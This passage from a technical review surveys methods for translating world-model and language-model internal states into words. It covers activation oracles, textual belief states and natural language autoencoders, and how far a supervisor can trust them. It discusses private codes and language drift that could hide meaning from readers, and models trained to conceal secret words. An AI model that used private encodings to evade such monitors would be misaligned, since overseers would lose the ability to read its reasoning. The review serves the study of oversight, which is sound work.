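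In another example, some papers and a bottle were in the living room, according to the text. The researchers sampled two rollouts with the same actions. In one, the papers were on the table and picking them up earned a reward, while in the other, the bottle was on the table and picking it up earned nothing. Both rollouts fit the text, so sampling only one would have hidden the uncertainty about what was on the table.

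All but one of these examples go from words to latent states. In the exception, the agent had seen plates on a kitchen counter, and after the words "the plates are in the", the model's most likely next token was "kitchen". This translates a small part of the agent's memory into words without a separate translator.

It is also only one example. HomeGrid has three rooms and places objects at random, so a model with no memory would still predict the right room about a third of the time. A proper test would use many such sentences and compare the model's log loss on the room's name with the log loss of a model trained without images. If the rooms were equally likely, the images could add at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information about the room.

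Asking a question this way also updates the agent's memory with every token of the prompt, so a supervisor should question a copy. The wording matters too. HomeGrid's hints are always true, so Dynalang has probably learned that a sentence beginning "i moved the plates to the" means the plates have moved, even if a supervisor typed it only as a question.

Other researchers have since built on the same idea, mostly to help agents understand language. Zidan and colleagues describe LUMOS, which learned robot skills that people can direct in words, even though fewer than 1% of its data had language annotations. Nguyen (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, objects that earlier methods either relied on limiting assumptions or lacked evidence that their policies could handle unfamiliar language. A supervisor who phrases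 a question in a new way could run into the same problem with unfamiliar language.

### What happens without the language loss

It is hard to tell whether the language loss itself helped Dynalang. On Messenger's first stage, Lin and colleagues compared Dynalang with six other ways of adding text to DreamerV3. One of these gave text directly to the policy instead of the world model and did much worse, but it removed text from both the world model's input and its loss. A cleaner ablation would keep the tokens as input and remove only CE(l̂, l). The researchers also added a loss for reconstructing images and text to R2D2, and its performance hardly changed.

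*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports a much clearer ablation. The agents, which had no world model, had to pick the odd one out of four objects. For example, one object might be green and the other three purple, while each shape and texture appeared in pairs. During training, a small network attached to the agent's memory learned to produce explanations, such as which feature made a choice right or wrong. Gradients from this task also trained the memory, and the agent didn't need the explanations after training.

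Agents trained this way solved the task over 90% of the time. Agents trained without the explanations stayed near chance in a 3D room and learned the task only partially in a simpler 2D one. An image-reconstruction loss was not an effective substitute, even though an image contains more information than a sentence. Explanations drawn at random from other situations didn't help either, so the benefit came from the content of the explanations.

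A second experiment bears on whether a policy uses the features that the language loss trains it to describe. In training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could succeed by using any of the three, but the explanations mentioned only one. At test time, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. More than 85% of the time, agents chose the object that was unique in the feature they had learned to explain, compared with 33% expected from picking among the three at random. Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour.

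A language loss can therefore lead a policy to use the features it describes. Allchin's auxiliary loss, which put a task's exact state into an agent's memory, had a similar effect. However, in Lampinen and colleagues' training, all three features predicted the reward equally well, so the explanations only had to determine which of them the agent used. The experiment doesn't show whether an agent trained to explain shape would still have acted on colour if colour had predicted the reward slightly better.

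Other systems don't always act on the information they represent. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied language models that navigate grid worlds presented as text. The agents often represented information about the situation and the value of actions more reliably than their behaviour reflected. Changes in an agent's beliefs also didn't consistently explain changes in which action it preferred. Language models are trained on far more text than any robot policy, so training on text evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent acts on what it can describe.

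Robot designers sometimes explicitly separate language output from the computation of actions. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) trains a robot policy with an extra branch that matches the policy's internal vectors to written reasoning, then deletes the branch before the robot is used. The policy never uses the branch's output to choose actions, so if someone kept the branch to read the robot's "reasoning", that output could be wrong without affecting the robot's movements.

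Most of the evidence suggests that language training helps with control. *Unified Embodied VLM Reasoning with Robotic Action via Autoregressive Discretized Pre-training* (2025) compared training recipes for a robot that picks up requested objects, and found that the decisive factor was including questions and answers about robot scenes in the final stage of training. Lampinen and colleagues warn that forcing a system to follow simple explanations might do harm in domains too complex for them. Their own agents could ignore the explanations when acting, which should limit that risk but also allows an agent's descriptions and decisions to diverge.

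### Semantic World Models: asking about the future instead of drawing it

*Semantic World Models* (Berg, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains a world model only to answer questions. It starts with PaliGemma, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, and adds one linear layer that turns each robot action into an input vector. The model receives the current image, a series of planned actions and a question about what will be true afterwards, such as "is the red star touching the blue cube?". It outputs the answer without predicting an image.

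The training data come from recordings of simulated robots, including some that act randomly or clumsily. For each moment in a recording, a program picks four points up to 20 steps ahead, looks up the objects' positions in the simulator and generates yes/no questions with their answers. Each question has several wordings. The researchers balanced the types of question and the yes and no answers, so the model can't score well by always predicting no. The loss is −log p(A | S, a, Q), where S is the image, a the actions, Q the question and A the answer.

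A task is a short list of questions with the desired answers, A\*, and weights, W. The value of a plan is

V(S, a) = Σ Wᵢ p(Aᵢ\* | S, a, Qᵢ).

For example, if the task is to push one block to another, the desired answer is "yes" to both "Are the blocks touching?" (weight 0.8) and "Are the blocks closer together?" (weight 0.2). If the model gives those answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9 for a plan, the plan's value is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42. The planner also adds up these values for shorter parts of the plan, which favours plans that succeed early.

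For easy tasks, the planner sampled many plans and refined the best, and it succeeded in 97–100% of trials. This method was too slow for harder tasks, so a policy trained by imitation proposed a plan, and the planner used the model's gradient to find small changes to the actions that would raise V. The table gives average success rates, with 50 trials per task.

| Tasks | Policy alone | With video prediction | With Semantic World Model |
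|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing blocks together | 14.4% | 45.2% | 81.6% |
| Stacking cubes | 45.3% | 46.7% | 76.0% |
| Two pushes in a row | 4.0% | 4.0% | 56.0% |
| Pushing, unfamiliar blocks | 54.0% | 61.0% | 82.0% |
| Stacking, unfamiliar background | 56.0% | 39.0% | 71.0% |

The video system predicted the future image and then had the Semantic World Model answer questions about it. The two systems therefore differed in whether they generated an image of the future, but their planners also differed. Generating video was so slow that the video system could try only 16 plans in each of ten rounds, without gradients. Its predictor also lacked PaliGemma's pretraining. The Semantic World Model's advantage may therefore come partly from needing less computation to plan.

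The gains show that the answers depended on the planned actions. If the model had based its answers only on the picture and the question, changing the actions wouldn't have changed V, and the gradient would have been zero. DILLO's results don't show which of its inputs the descriptions depended on.

The model's answers were correct 92.9% of the time for recorded block-pushing and 88.3% of the time with unfamiliar blocks. These figures may overstate the accuracy of the answers a supervisor would read, because the planner searches for actions for which the model answers yes, and some of those yes answers will be wrong.

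It is also unclear what such an answer could be faithful to. FOREWARN's world model computed a future before it was put into words, so the narration could describe that future incorrectly. A Semantic World Model computes each answer separately, with the question as one of its inputs. Its answers are predictions, but they are not descriptions of a single predicted future. They need not be consistent, so the model might output "yes" both to whether the star will be left of the cube and to whether it will be right of it.

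The robot relies only on the answers to the task's own questions. A supervisor can also ask whether the yellow block will move, but the answer may be correct without having influenced the plan.

Like Das and colleagues' decoder, the model learns only from questions a programmer thought to generate. Replacing the simulator with a large VLM could ease this limitation, and such models answered correctly 87–92% of the time in preliminary tests.

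### Textual belief states: nothing gets past the words

Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Belief States for World Models*, put text between a model's observations and its predictions. They used text games in which the player explores rooms and cooks, so the observations were already words. A single language model does three jobs:

1. It reads the history, h, and writes a belief state, ŝ, as a list of facts such as "at(P, kitchen)", where P is the player.
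2. It reads that list and the next action, a, and writes the list of facts that will hold afterwards.
3. It reads the new list and the action, and writes the observation, o, that the player will see.

Steps 2 and 3 have no access to the history. Gao and colleagues call this strict mediation. Dreamer has the same structure, with vectors in place of text. In a leaky model, the later steps can also read the history. The belief state may then be useless even if every prediction is perfect, because the model can write the same state every time and predict from the history instead.

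With strict mediation, good predictions do say something about the text. Let ε be the average KL divergence from the true probabilities of the next observation to those the model assigns after reading ŝ. It splits into two parts:

ε = I(o; h | ŝ, a) + E[KL(p(o | ŝ, a) ‖ p_θ(o | ŝ, a))].

The first part is the information about the next observation that the history contains but the text omits. The second is the model's failure to make the best use of the text. Since the second can't be negative, the missing information is at most ε. So if a model predicts almost perfectly, its text must contain almost everything in the history that is relevant to the next observation.

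The paper also states a stronger-sounding result, that a model whose overall predictions are perfect must have a sufficient belief state, but this holds only if the model writes its states without randomness. Suppose a ball appears next with probability 0.9 after one history and 0.1 after another. A model could write "ball" 90% of the time after the first and 10% of the time after the second, and always predict what it wrote. Its overall predictions would be right, but the word "ball" wouldn't reveal which history had occurred. The bound on ε still holds in this example because it depends on the prediction made from each written state, and those predictions are far too confident.

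### What "identifiable" leaves open

Gao and colleagues call their representations identifiable, meaning that prediction accuracy tests whether the information is there. It doesn't test what the words mean. If the model wrote "open" for every closed door and "closed" for every open one, and read them with those swapped meanings, its predictions and ε would stay the same. The same is true of any code that the model can write and read consistently, including one that looks like English.

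Their experiments show that rewarding prediction alone does little to keep the text in the required format. When the model was rewarded only for correct observations, it scored 0.733 out of 1 on predicting the next observation, but the states it wrote were largely invalid. With the full set of rewards, it scored 0.729. One of those rewards compares the facts in the belief state with those in the predicted observation, using a parser that reads the words literally. This ties words to their ordinary meanings, at least for whatever the observation mentions. The researchers also fixed the list of permitted terms and defined each one in the prompt.

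Even so, an example state from the finished system includes "fried(cookbook)", although the history mentions neither frying nor a cookbook. This may be an error, or the phrase may have come to signal something else. One of the training rewards is computed by deleting each fact in turn and checking whether the prediction gets worse, which would show whether the model used this fact but not what it used it for.

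Strict mediation cost little in accuracy. The table gives observation scores for the model with 4 billion parameters.

| What the prediction is based on | Cooking game, 1 step | Cooking game, 9 steps | Science game, 1 step | Science game, 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History only | 0.728 | 0.505 | 0.793 | 0.654 |
| Text state and history | 0.693 | 0.433 | 0.695 | 0.678 |
| Vector state only | 0.678 | 0.402 | 0.615 | 0.597 |
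| Text state only | 0.729 | 0.570 | 0.788 | 0.775 |

The text-only model matched the history-based one at a single step and did better after nine steps, when a model without a state has to build on its own earlier predictions. The poor result for vectors isn't good evidence against them, because that version was trained differently. The test world was also made of text, which favored text. A robot's camera shows things that have no good name, and a text bottleneck would drop them.

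Each training step took 1.58 times as much compute as a step for the leaky model, and nearly 18 times as much as a step of ordinary training on the history alone. Gao and colleagues didn't test whether an agent could plan or act well with these states.

### Acting from text alone

*ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) tests the use of written beliefs to control an agent's actions. Its agents are language models that play guessing games and solve problems over many turns. After each turn, the agent rewrites a short text stating its beliefs, then chooses its next action from that text without seeing the history.

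Without further training, this usually made the agents worse. In the settings with the largest drops, success fell by 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared with having the full history. The beliefs showed that agents did worse because they drew wrong conclusions from a clue, or "remembered" turns that had never happened, and then carried the mistake forward.

Training narrowed the gap, especially when the researchers also rewarded good beliefs. In a code-guessing game, a 7-billion-parameter agent with the full history made 9.7 wrong guesses on average. An agent limited to its text belief made 10.8, and one also rewarded for good beliefs made 9.0. In a programming task, the agent with the full history passed 51.9% of tests, the agent limited to its text belief passed 45.5%, and the one also rewarded for good beliefs passed 47.9%. A text bottleneck can therefore reduce an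 agent's performance, though in the guessing game rewarding good beliefs eliminated the loss.

The guessing game's grader protects better against beliefs written in a private code than the programming task's does. In the guessing game, a separate language model read each belief and a program checked it against the digits that were still possible, so a private code would have failed. In the programming task, beliefs were graded by how well the agent itself could reconstruct the latest message from them, so an agent that wrote and read the same private code could score well. Lidayan and colleagues found the beliefs readable on inspection, but didn't measure whether an outside reader could use them as well as the agent did.

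Some designs let information around the text. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) has an agent write its beliefs as separate claims with stated degrees of confidence, but its policy sees the current observation too, so an action needn't depend on the claims. *LAMB* (2026) goes back to vectors, partly to avoid the time it takes to write beliefs out, and uses losses that predict meaning to shape them. That brings back the first worry, that the policy may use whatever the losses don't describe. (A text bottleneck can also serve purely for inspection, outside the agent's own computation.)

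### Tests for private meanings

Reinforcement learning can pull words away from their usual meanings. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) further trained two translation systems, which passed messages to each other in a natural language, on the success of the final translation. The language of the messages drifted dramatically, but tying them to images helped preserve their meaning. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes the same problem in current language models. When training rewards only the final answer, nothing keeps the written reasoning in ordinary English, and in one example terms had even come to refer to different things.

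Private meanings are hardest to notice when the text stays fluent. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) proposes a way to detect them in a game where a speaker describes an object and a listener has to pick it out. The test compares a listener trained together with the speaker to a human listener. If the trained listener does better, the speaker may be relying on meanings that people don't share. For one system, which chose among ready-made sentences, the trained listener scored 0.88 and people scored 0.92, so there was no sign of private meanings.

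The same comparison would work for textual belief states. Researchers could give the list of facts and the next action to a language model that had no part in the training, and see whether it predicts the next observation as well as the original model does. The two models would need similar skill at the game, since the new one might do worse only because it hasn't learned the rules. Training it on the simulator's true facts would teach it the rules without exposing it to any private code in the original model's lists.

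When a world model takes text as input, researchers can change only the words. *LaLa-World* (2026), whose world model receives actions as sentences, reverses direction words and swaps words for large and small, then measures how much worse the predictions get. A similar test on Dynalang would replace "kitchen" with "living room" in a hint and check where the agent goes. Dynalang's scores on HomeGrid suggest that the agent would go to the living room, but they don't show whether it would also act on a sentence that its own world model had predicted.

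## Testing whose knowledge a description conveys

A translator built on a large language model already has extensive knowledge of the world before it reads any latent state. If it writes that a robot expects a dropped glass to break, that expectation could come from the robot's latent state or from the translator's own knowledge. Li and colleagues ran experiments to distinguish these two sources in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They translated the states of language models, so their scores don't show how well a robot's states can be translated. But their method of controlling what knowledge the translated model and its translator each have can still be used for robots.

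They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal vectors but not by reading the model's input or prompting the model. The target is the model whose vectors are inspected.

### Two ways to put a language model's vectors into words

Patchscopes needs no training. Researchers take the target model's vector for the last word of a text and insert it into a second run of a language model, in place of the x in a prompt such as "The official currency of x", which the second model then continues. Li and colleagues inserted each vector at every layer of the second model, one layer at a time, and scored generously, counting a success if any of the attempts contained the correct answer.

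LatentQA trains the translator on sets of activations, questions and answers, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Researchers give the target a prompt that sets up some attribute, such as a persona, and record the resulting vectors. They then fine-tune a second model, the translator, to answer questions about that attribute from the vectors. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the translator received a vector for every word of the input, while Patchscopes received only one.

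### Answering from the input alone

The first experiment used six kinds of fact from earlier researchers' evaluations of both methods. For example, the target read a phrase about the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, and the translator had to name the country's currency. For comparison, an ordinary copy of the same model received the phrase and the question but no vectors.

With Llama as both target and translator, the text-only model scored 0.64 on average, the same as the LatentQA translator. Patchscopes scored 0.38. With Ministral, a model from another family, the text-only model scored 0.68, the LatentQA translator 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27.

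The LatentQA translator never received the phrase about the coin, so it must have extracted some information from the vectors. But it could have recovered the words "New Zealand" and then supplied the currency from its own knowledge, so the benchmark can't show that the target had that knowledge.

Even with equal averages, the vectors may have held information that the text lacked, because two systems that are each right 64% of the time could both be right on as few as 28% of the questions. Giving a translator both the text and the vectors, as in conditional probing, would show whether the vectors add anything.

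Li and colleagues then checked that the input could be recovered. They trained another copy of Llama to rebuild the text from all the vectors in one layer, which it did almost word for word. An ordinary Llama that read only the rebuilt text again averaged 0.64. Text rebuilt from a single vector kept the original's structure but lost the details. For example, a team's move to Pizza Hut Park in 2005 became a move to the Emirates Stadium.

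A translator can therefore succeed by recovering the target's input text and then answering from the translator's own knowledge. Researchers call the first step text inversion. Similarly, a translator for a robot could rebuild the camera image from the robot's latent state and caption it. The caption could describe the room correctly without containing anything the robot had inferred.

### Facts that only the target has learned

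To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues invented 72 people and gave each a country and five favourites, such as a food and a sport. They fine-tuned the target on hundreds of biographies and interviews for each person. The target then read only "My name is" followed by the name, and the translator had to supply the rest from the target's vectors. This test is called PersonaQA, and it has three versions:

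- **Original:** the facts suit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket.
- **Shuffled:** the same facts belong to different people, so Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing.
- **Invented:** names and facts are both made up. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

The table gives the LatentQA translator's accuracy with Llama. For the last column, it read the target that had learned the shuffled facts, but the researchers scored the translator's answers against the original facts.

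| Attribute | Original | Shuffled | Invented | Shuffled target, original answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Food | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Drink | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Music | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Sport | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Board game | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.42 |

The most damaging result is in the last column, where the translator named the country that suited the person's name 94% of the time, although the target had learned a different country. Someone who trusted the translation would have been misinformed about what the target knew.

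The zeros for invented facts are weaker evidence. To score at all, the translator had to produce words like "Veloria" that it had never encountered. The target could recall between 50% and 92% of these facts, depending on the attribute, so they were in its weights, but they may not have been in its vectors by the time it had read "My name is Gravos Brixuna". Omitting a fact that the vectors don't contain isn't a translation error, though making one up is.

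Li and colleagues next taught the LatentQA translator about the invented world, using 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. On people held out from its training, the translator averaged 0.24 across the six attributes, and a simple probe trained on the target's vectors averaged 0.25. The researchers then gave the translator vectors from an ordinary Llama that had never learned any of these facts, and it averaged 0.27.

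Even a faithful translator would score above zero with the uninformed target, contrary to their argument, because a blind guess among ten possible answers is right at least a tenth of the time. Comparing the two targets is more informative. The translator did no better with the informed target than with the uninformed one, so there is no sign that it got the facts from the target.

### When the translator is a different kind of model

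In most of these experiments, the translator began as a copy of the target or of the model the target was fine-tuned from. When Li and colleagues used LatentQA to train Ministral to read Llama's vectors, it averaged 0.08 on the six kinds of fact, compared with 0.64 when Llama read its own. When the target had read about paella in the Balearic Islands, Ministral named Japan as the dish's country of origin. The researchers acknowledge that better training might have helped.

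This matters for robots because a robot's translator is always a different kind of model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a language model learns to explain its own internals better than other models do, including more capable ones, and that explanations improve the more similar the two models are. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes this advantage to architecture, since a model already works in its own internal code, while any other model needs an extra step to align the two codes.

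Later work shows that training can supply this step. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) adds a small network that converts one model's vectors into inputs for another. Its results across model families are close to those of models reading their own vectors. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) goes further by rewarding the translator for the reconstructions that best preserve the original text. When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model read Llama's vectors, this method scored 0.624 on questions about that text, compared with 0.492 for the best earlier method, in which Llama read its own vectors.

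Both papers measure how well a translator recovers the input, so neither shows that one model family can read knowledge that another has added to that input. Still, their results suggest that Ministral's failure is a training problem. Zhao and colleagues also have one model rebuild the text without access to the question and another answer from the rebuilt text alone. A supervisor can then check whether a detail was in the rebuilt text or appeared only in the answer.

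When the translator is a copy of the model it describes, pasting a vector from one into the other may simply let the translator finish the computation that the first model began. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that tests across model families give cleaner evidence about whose knowledge a description conveys. A robot's policy and a language model are already different models, so translating between them avoids this problem automatically.

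### Secret words and the dispute over Activation Oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) responded to Li and colleagues by training translators on about a million varied examples. These included LatentQA's questions, yes/no questions about texts, and a task in which the translator received the vectors for some words and predicted the words before or after them. The researchers then used the translators, without further training, on fine-tuned copies of the target model that had learned something new.

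One test used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The input didn't contain the word. The oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that inspects a model's internals.

Li and colleagues' dataset wasn't public, so Karvonen and colleagues built their own shuffled version of PersonaQA with 100 people. On the open-weight models, accuracy was about 5% for an untrained translator and about 14% for the full oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%. Often only three to five of the 100 people shared an answer, so always giving that answer would be right 3–5% of the time. The oracles evidently got some of these facts from the target's vectors, but they were wrong 65–86% of the time, so their answers are of little use to a supervisor.

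The low scores may be partly due to the target models. The fine-tuned models recalled over 80% of the facts when asked open questions like those in their training, but they answered only about 55% of yes/no questions about the same facts correctly. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the vectors may not represent the facts robustly, in which case even a perfect translator would score badly.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the released oracles on more realistic tasks and got much worse results. When they asked an oracle what answer the target was about to give to an arithmetic problem, it kept answering "10" or "12", whether the true answer was 138 or −8369. In another experiment, they ran the oracle without any vectors on topics that Chinese models avoid or lie about. Its answers were at least as good as with the vectors, because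 the oracle came from the same model family and already knew the censored facts.

Their most useful test here kept the words the same and changed the situation behind them. A target worked on a logic problem that was either complete or missing a key fact. In both cases, the oracle received vectors from the same neutral phrase, such as "That means we only need to". It gave the same answer about whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases. This suggests that it was responding to the words, but the vectors for such a short phrase may not have recorded the target's confusion at all.

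In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) replied that the oracles had more signal than some of these results suggest. On a test of whether a model's reasoning had been biased towards the user's opinion, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, because it nearly always answered "no". Yet it usually gave "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct, with an AUROC of 0.83. This may not settle the dispute, because Jakkli and colleagues had found an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.60 on their own version of the task.

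Bauer and colleagues also improved the training, partly by writing questions that are hard to answer from the text alone, but they report that the new oracles still hallucinate frequently. One remedy is to ask each question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight samples agree. In a secret-word test, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but discarded about four-fifths of the cases. Agreement only shows that an answer is stable, however. A translator that always guesses "Pakistan" from the name Mohammad Aziz would give the same answer in all ten samples.

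The clearest positive result so far comes from Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They used translators trained to describe a vector in text from which another network can rebuild it. For each of four language models, they made three copies, one concealing the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". All three copies received the same prompt, and the same translator described their vectors. It named the copy's own secret word at 12–25% of positions in the prompt, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%.

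Neither the prompt nor the translator's prior knowledge can explain that difference, since both were the same throughout. Li and colleagues' findings therefore don't rule out that a translator can convey what only the target has learned. But a model trained around one secret word is an easy case. Jakkli and colleagues point out that such training may work much like adding a constant vector to the model's activations, and they found that the oracles were good at detecting even faint additions of that kind.

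### The equivalent tests for a robot

A robot has no input text, but its translator could draw on the camera image, the planned actions or the translator's own expectations about the world, and each of these sources needs a different test.

**Observation only.** Researchers train a second translator on the same descriptions but give it the robot's camera images instead of the latent state. It should get all the images so far, since the latent state may contain information from earlier ones. A strong enough translator can usually answer questions about the room from the images alone, so questions about the robot are more revealing, such as whether its world model predicts a reward for opening the left door. Researchers can compute the correct answer by running the world model, without human annotation.

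In the **actions-only** comparison, the translator receives the planned actions but a constant in place of the latent state. *Describe-Then-Act* does not include this comparison.

In a **latent-state swap**, researchers replace one episode's latent state with another's and leave the translator, image and actions unchanged. If the text still describes the first episode, it came from the other inputs. A drop in accuracy alone is weak evidence that the text conveys the latent state, because the mismatched inputs may confuse the translator. Researchers should therefore check whether the new text describes the episode that supplied the latent state.

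A less drastic version of the test, similar to the one with identical phrases, is possible when the robot has a memory. In one episode the robot watches the ball roll behind the left door, and in another behind the right door. Both doors then close, and the robot waits until its camera shows the same picture in both episodes. A translator that receives this picture and the latent state can correctly identify where the ball is in both episodes only by reading the robot's memory.

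**A contradictory world.** This test is the counterpart of the shuffled PersonaQA. Suppose robot A learns its world model in rooms where the ball is behind the left door 90% of the time. Robot B starts as a copy of A and continues training in rooms where the ball is behind the right door 90% of the time. Researchers train the translator only on A. They then show both robots the same closed doors and have each world model simulate opening the left one.

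A's imagined rollouts should usually contain a ball, and B's usually shouldn't. If the translator mentions a ball equally often for both, the mentions are coming from the translator. If it mentions one for 85% of A's rollouts and 20% of B's, the difference of 65 percentage points must come from the latent states, since nothing else differs. The same method could show whether a ball in a decoded frame came from the dynamics model or the decoder, if researchers freeze the decoder before B's extra training.

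The disputes over language models suggest two precautions. First, researchers should also ask about things the two worlds share, such as the colour of the wall, because the extra training might change B's internal code so much that the translator misreads everything. Second, they should confirm that B has learned to expect the ball on the right, for instance from the rewards its world model predicts. If B hasn't learned this, a sentence that looks like a gloss might be a faithful report of what B still expects.

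Agent researchers have run parts of the first two tests. Das and colleagues' blank-image baseline rules out only guessing from the questions, but Bush and colleagues ran a true observation-only test by probing the raw Sokoban board. Wu and colleagues came close to combining both tests when they gave a VLM the current image and the planned actions.

None of these three groups reports swapping latent states between episodes or training an agent in a contradictory world. Das and colleagues' simulator would suit the second test well because it already rearranges the room for every episode. Making every chair blue for one agent and red for another would require little more than changing its settings.

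## Testing a description by rebuilding the latent state from it

A round trip can train and score a translator without the supplied descriptions or answers that most translators learn from. One model describes a latent state in words, and a second model tries to rebuild the state from those words alone. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the words must have carried much of the information in it.

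In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to the internal vectors, or activations, of Anthropic's Claude models. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev (2026) independently developed nearly the same method, building on the design of Activation Oracles. Torrielli and colleagues also used translators of this kind in their secret-word test.

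### Training a verbalizer and a reconstructor together

The first model, the activation verbalizer, starts as a copy of the language model under study (the "target"). It receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation in place of one word. The second model, the activation reconstructor, starts as a copy of the target up to the layer the activation came from. It receives only the description, and a learned linear map with an offset turns the reconstructor's last internal vector into an estimate of the activation.

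With h for an activation, V for the verbalizer, R for the reconstructor and d for a description, the loss is

L = E ‖h − R(d)‖², where d ~ V(d | h).

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Both models learn from the same batch of activations. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the original activation from the description. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, because gradients can't pass through its choice of words. In the version released for open models, it samples several descriptions of the same activation, and each receives a reward of −‖h − R(d)‖². Training makes the descriptions that scored above the group's average more likely.

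Plain copies of the target were a poor starting point, because a model writes nonsense about an activation if it has never received one in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and summarize what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. Training both models on these summaries, paired with the target's activations, gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4. Joint training then raised it to 0.6–0.8, with a penalty that kept the verbalizer's language close to the style it had learned from the summaries.

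### What the score does not require

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the loss does not require a description to be readable or true. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

Suppose the latent state of the robot facing two doors is two numbers, one for which door is open and one for the wall's colour, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. Always guessing the average, (0, 0), gives an error of 2. The reconstructor can recover the first number from "the left door is open" but has to guess 0 for the second, so the error is 1 and the FVE is 0.5. Adding "the wall is blue" to the description brings the FVE to 1.

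A sentence that appeared in every description, such as "there is a ball behind the left door", wouldn't help the reconstructor, and under a length limit it would take space from other sentences, so training would probably remove it. Zhang and Turner (2026) tried something similar in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?*, adding to every summary a sentence that called for the destruction of Carthage. The sentence disappeared from the verbalizer's output within 100 training iterations.

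A false sentence can pass this test if it varies with the latent state. The verbalizer could write "the ball is behind the left door" whenever the left door is open, and do the same for the right door. The reconstructor would perfectly recover which door is open, although the latent state contains nothing about a ball. The verbalizer could also swap "left" and "right" throughout, as in Gao and colleagues' textual belief states. Belief matching would detect the swap because it compares each phrase with how people use it.

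*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves the general result that consistently relabelling every description leaves all reconstruction scores unchanged if the reconstructor learns to undo the relabelling. A person who takes the relabelled descriptions literally may still form false beliefs.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a related philosophical objection. Suppose a description states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that it causes the model to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the activation, so the second could be false without lowering the reconstruction score. Reconstruction is therefore especially weak evidence about what the model relies on.

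The score can also fail to reward a true and useful statement. When all vectors have length 1, the squared distance between an activation h and a guess u is 2 − 2h·u. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out that the lowest expected error is then 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. A description that narrows this to "left or right" rules out half the possibilities, but μ is zero with or without it, so the lowest expected error stays at 2 and the score doesn't improve.

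Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. Knowing that the answer is left or right does help remove it. Across three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the usefulness gained from training while limiting the increase in unsupported claims.

### The right theme with the wrong details

Descriptions become more informative as reconstruction improves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests of whether a reader could recover known facts from the descriptions, and scores rose during training for all three Claude models. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test for Opus 4.6. The researchers note that a language model given the original text would probably do well too, so the tests are useful for comparing stages of training but don't show that the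 descriptions reveal anything hidden.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides better evidence of that. Bazzani and Mossing asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read descriptions of its activations than when it read the text. The activations apparently held information that the model couldn't report when asked.

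The details are much less reliable. Lek and colleagues tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A separate language model read each description and tried to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates. Another model split each description into claims and checked them against the text that came before the activation.

| Model described | True continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
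|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The last column may overstate the problem, because a description can be right about what the model predicts will come next even if the earlier text doesn't support it. But many of the errors are inventions. For a text about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave his name as Kristopher Ellis and then as Tracy Ellzell.

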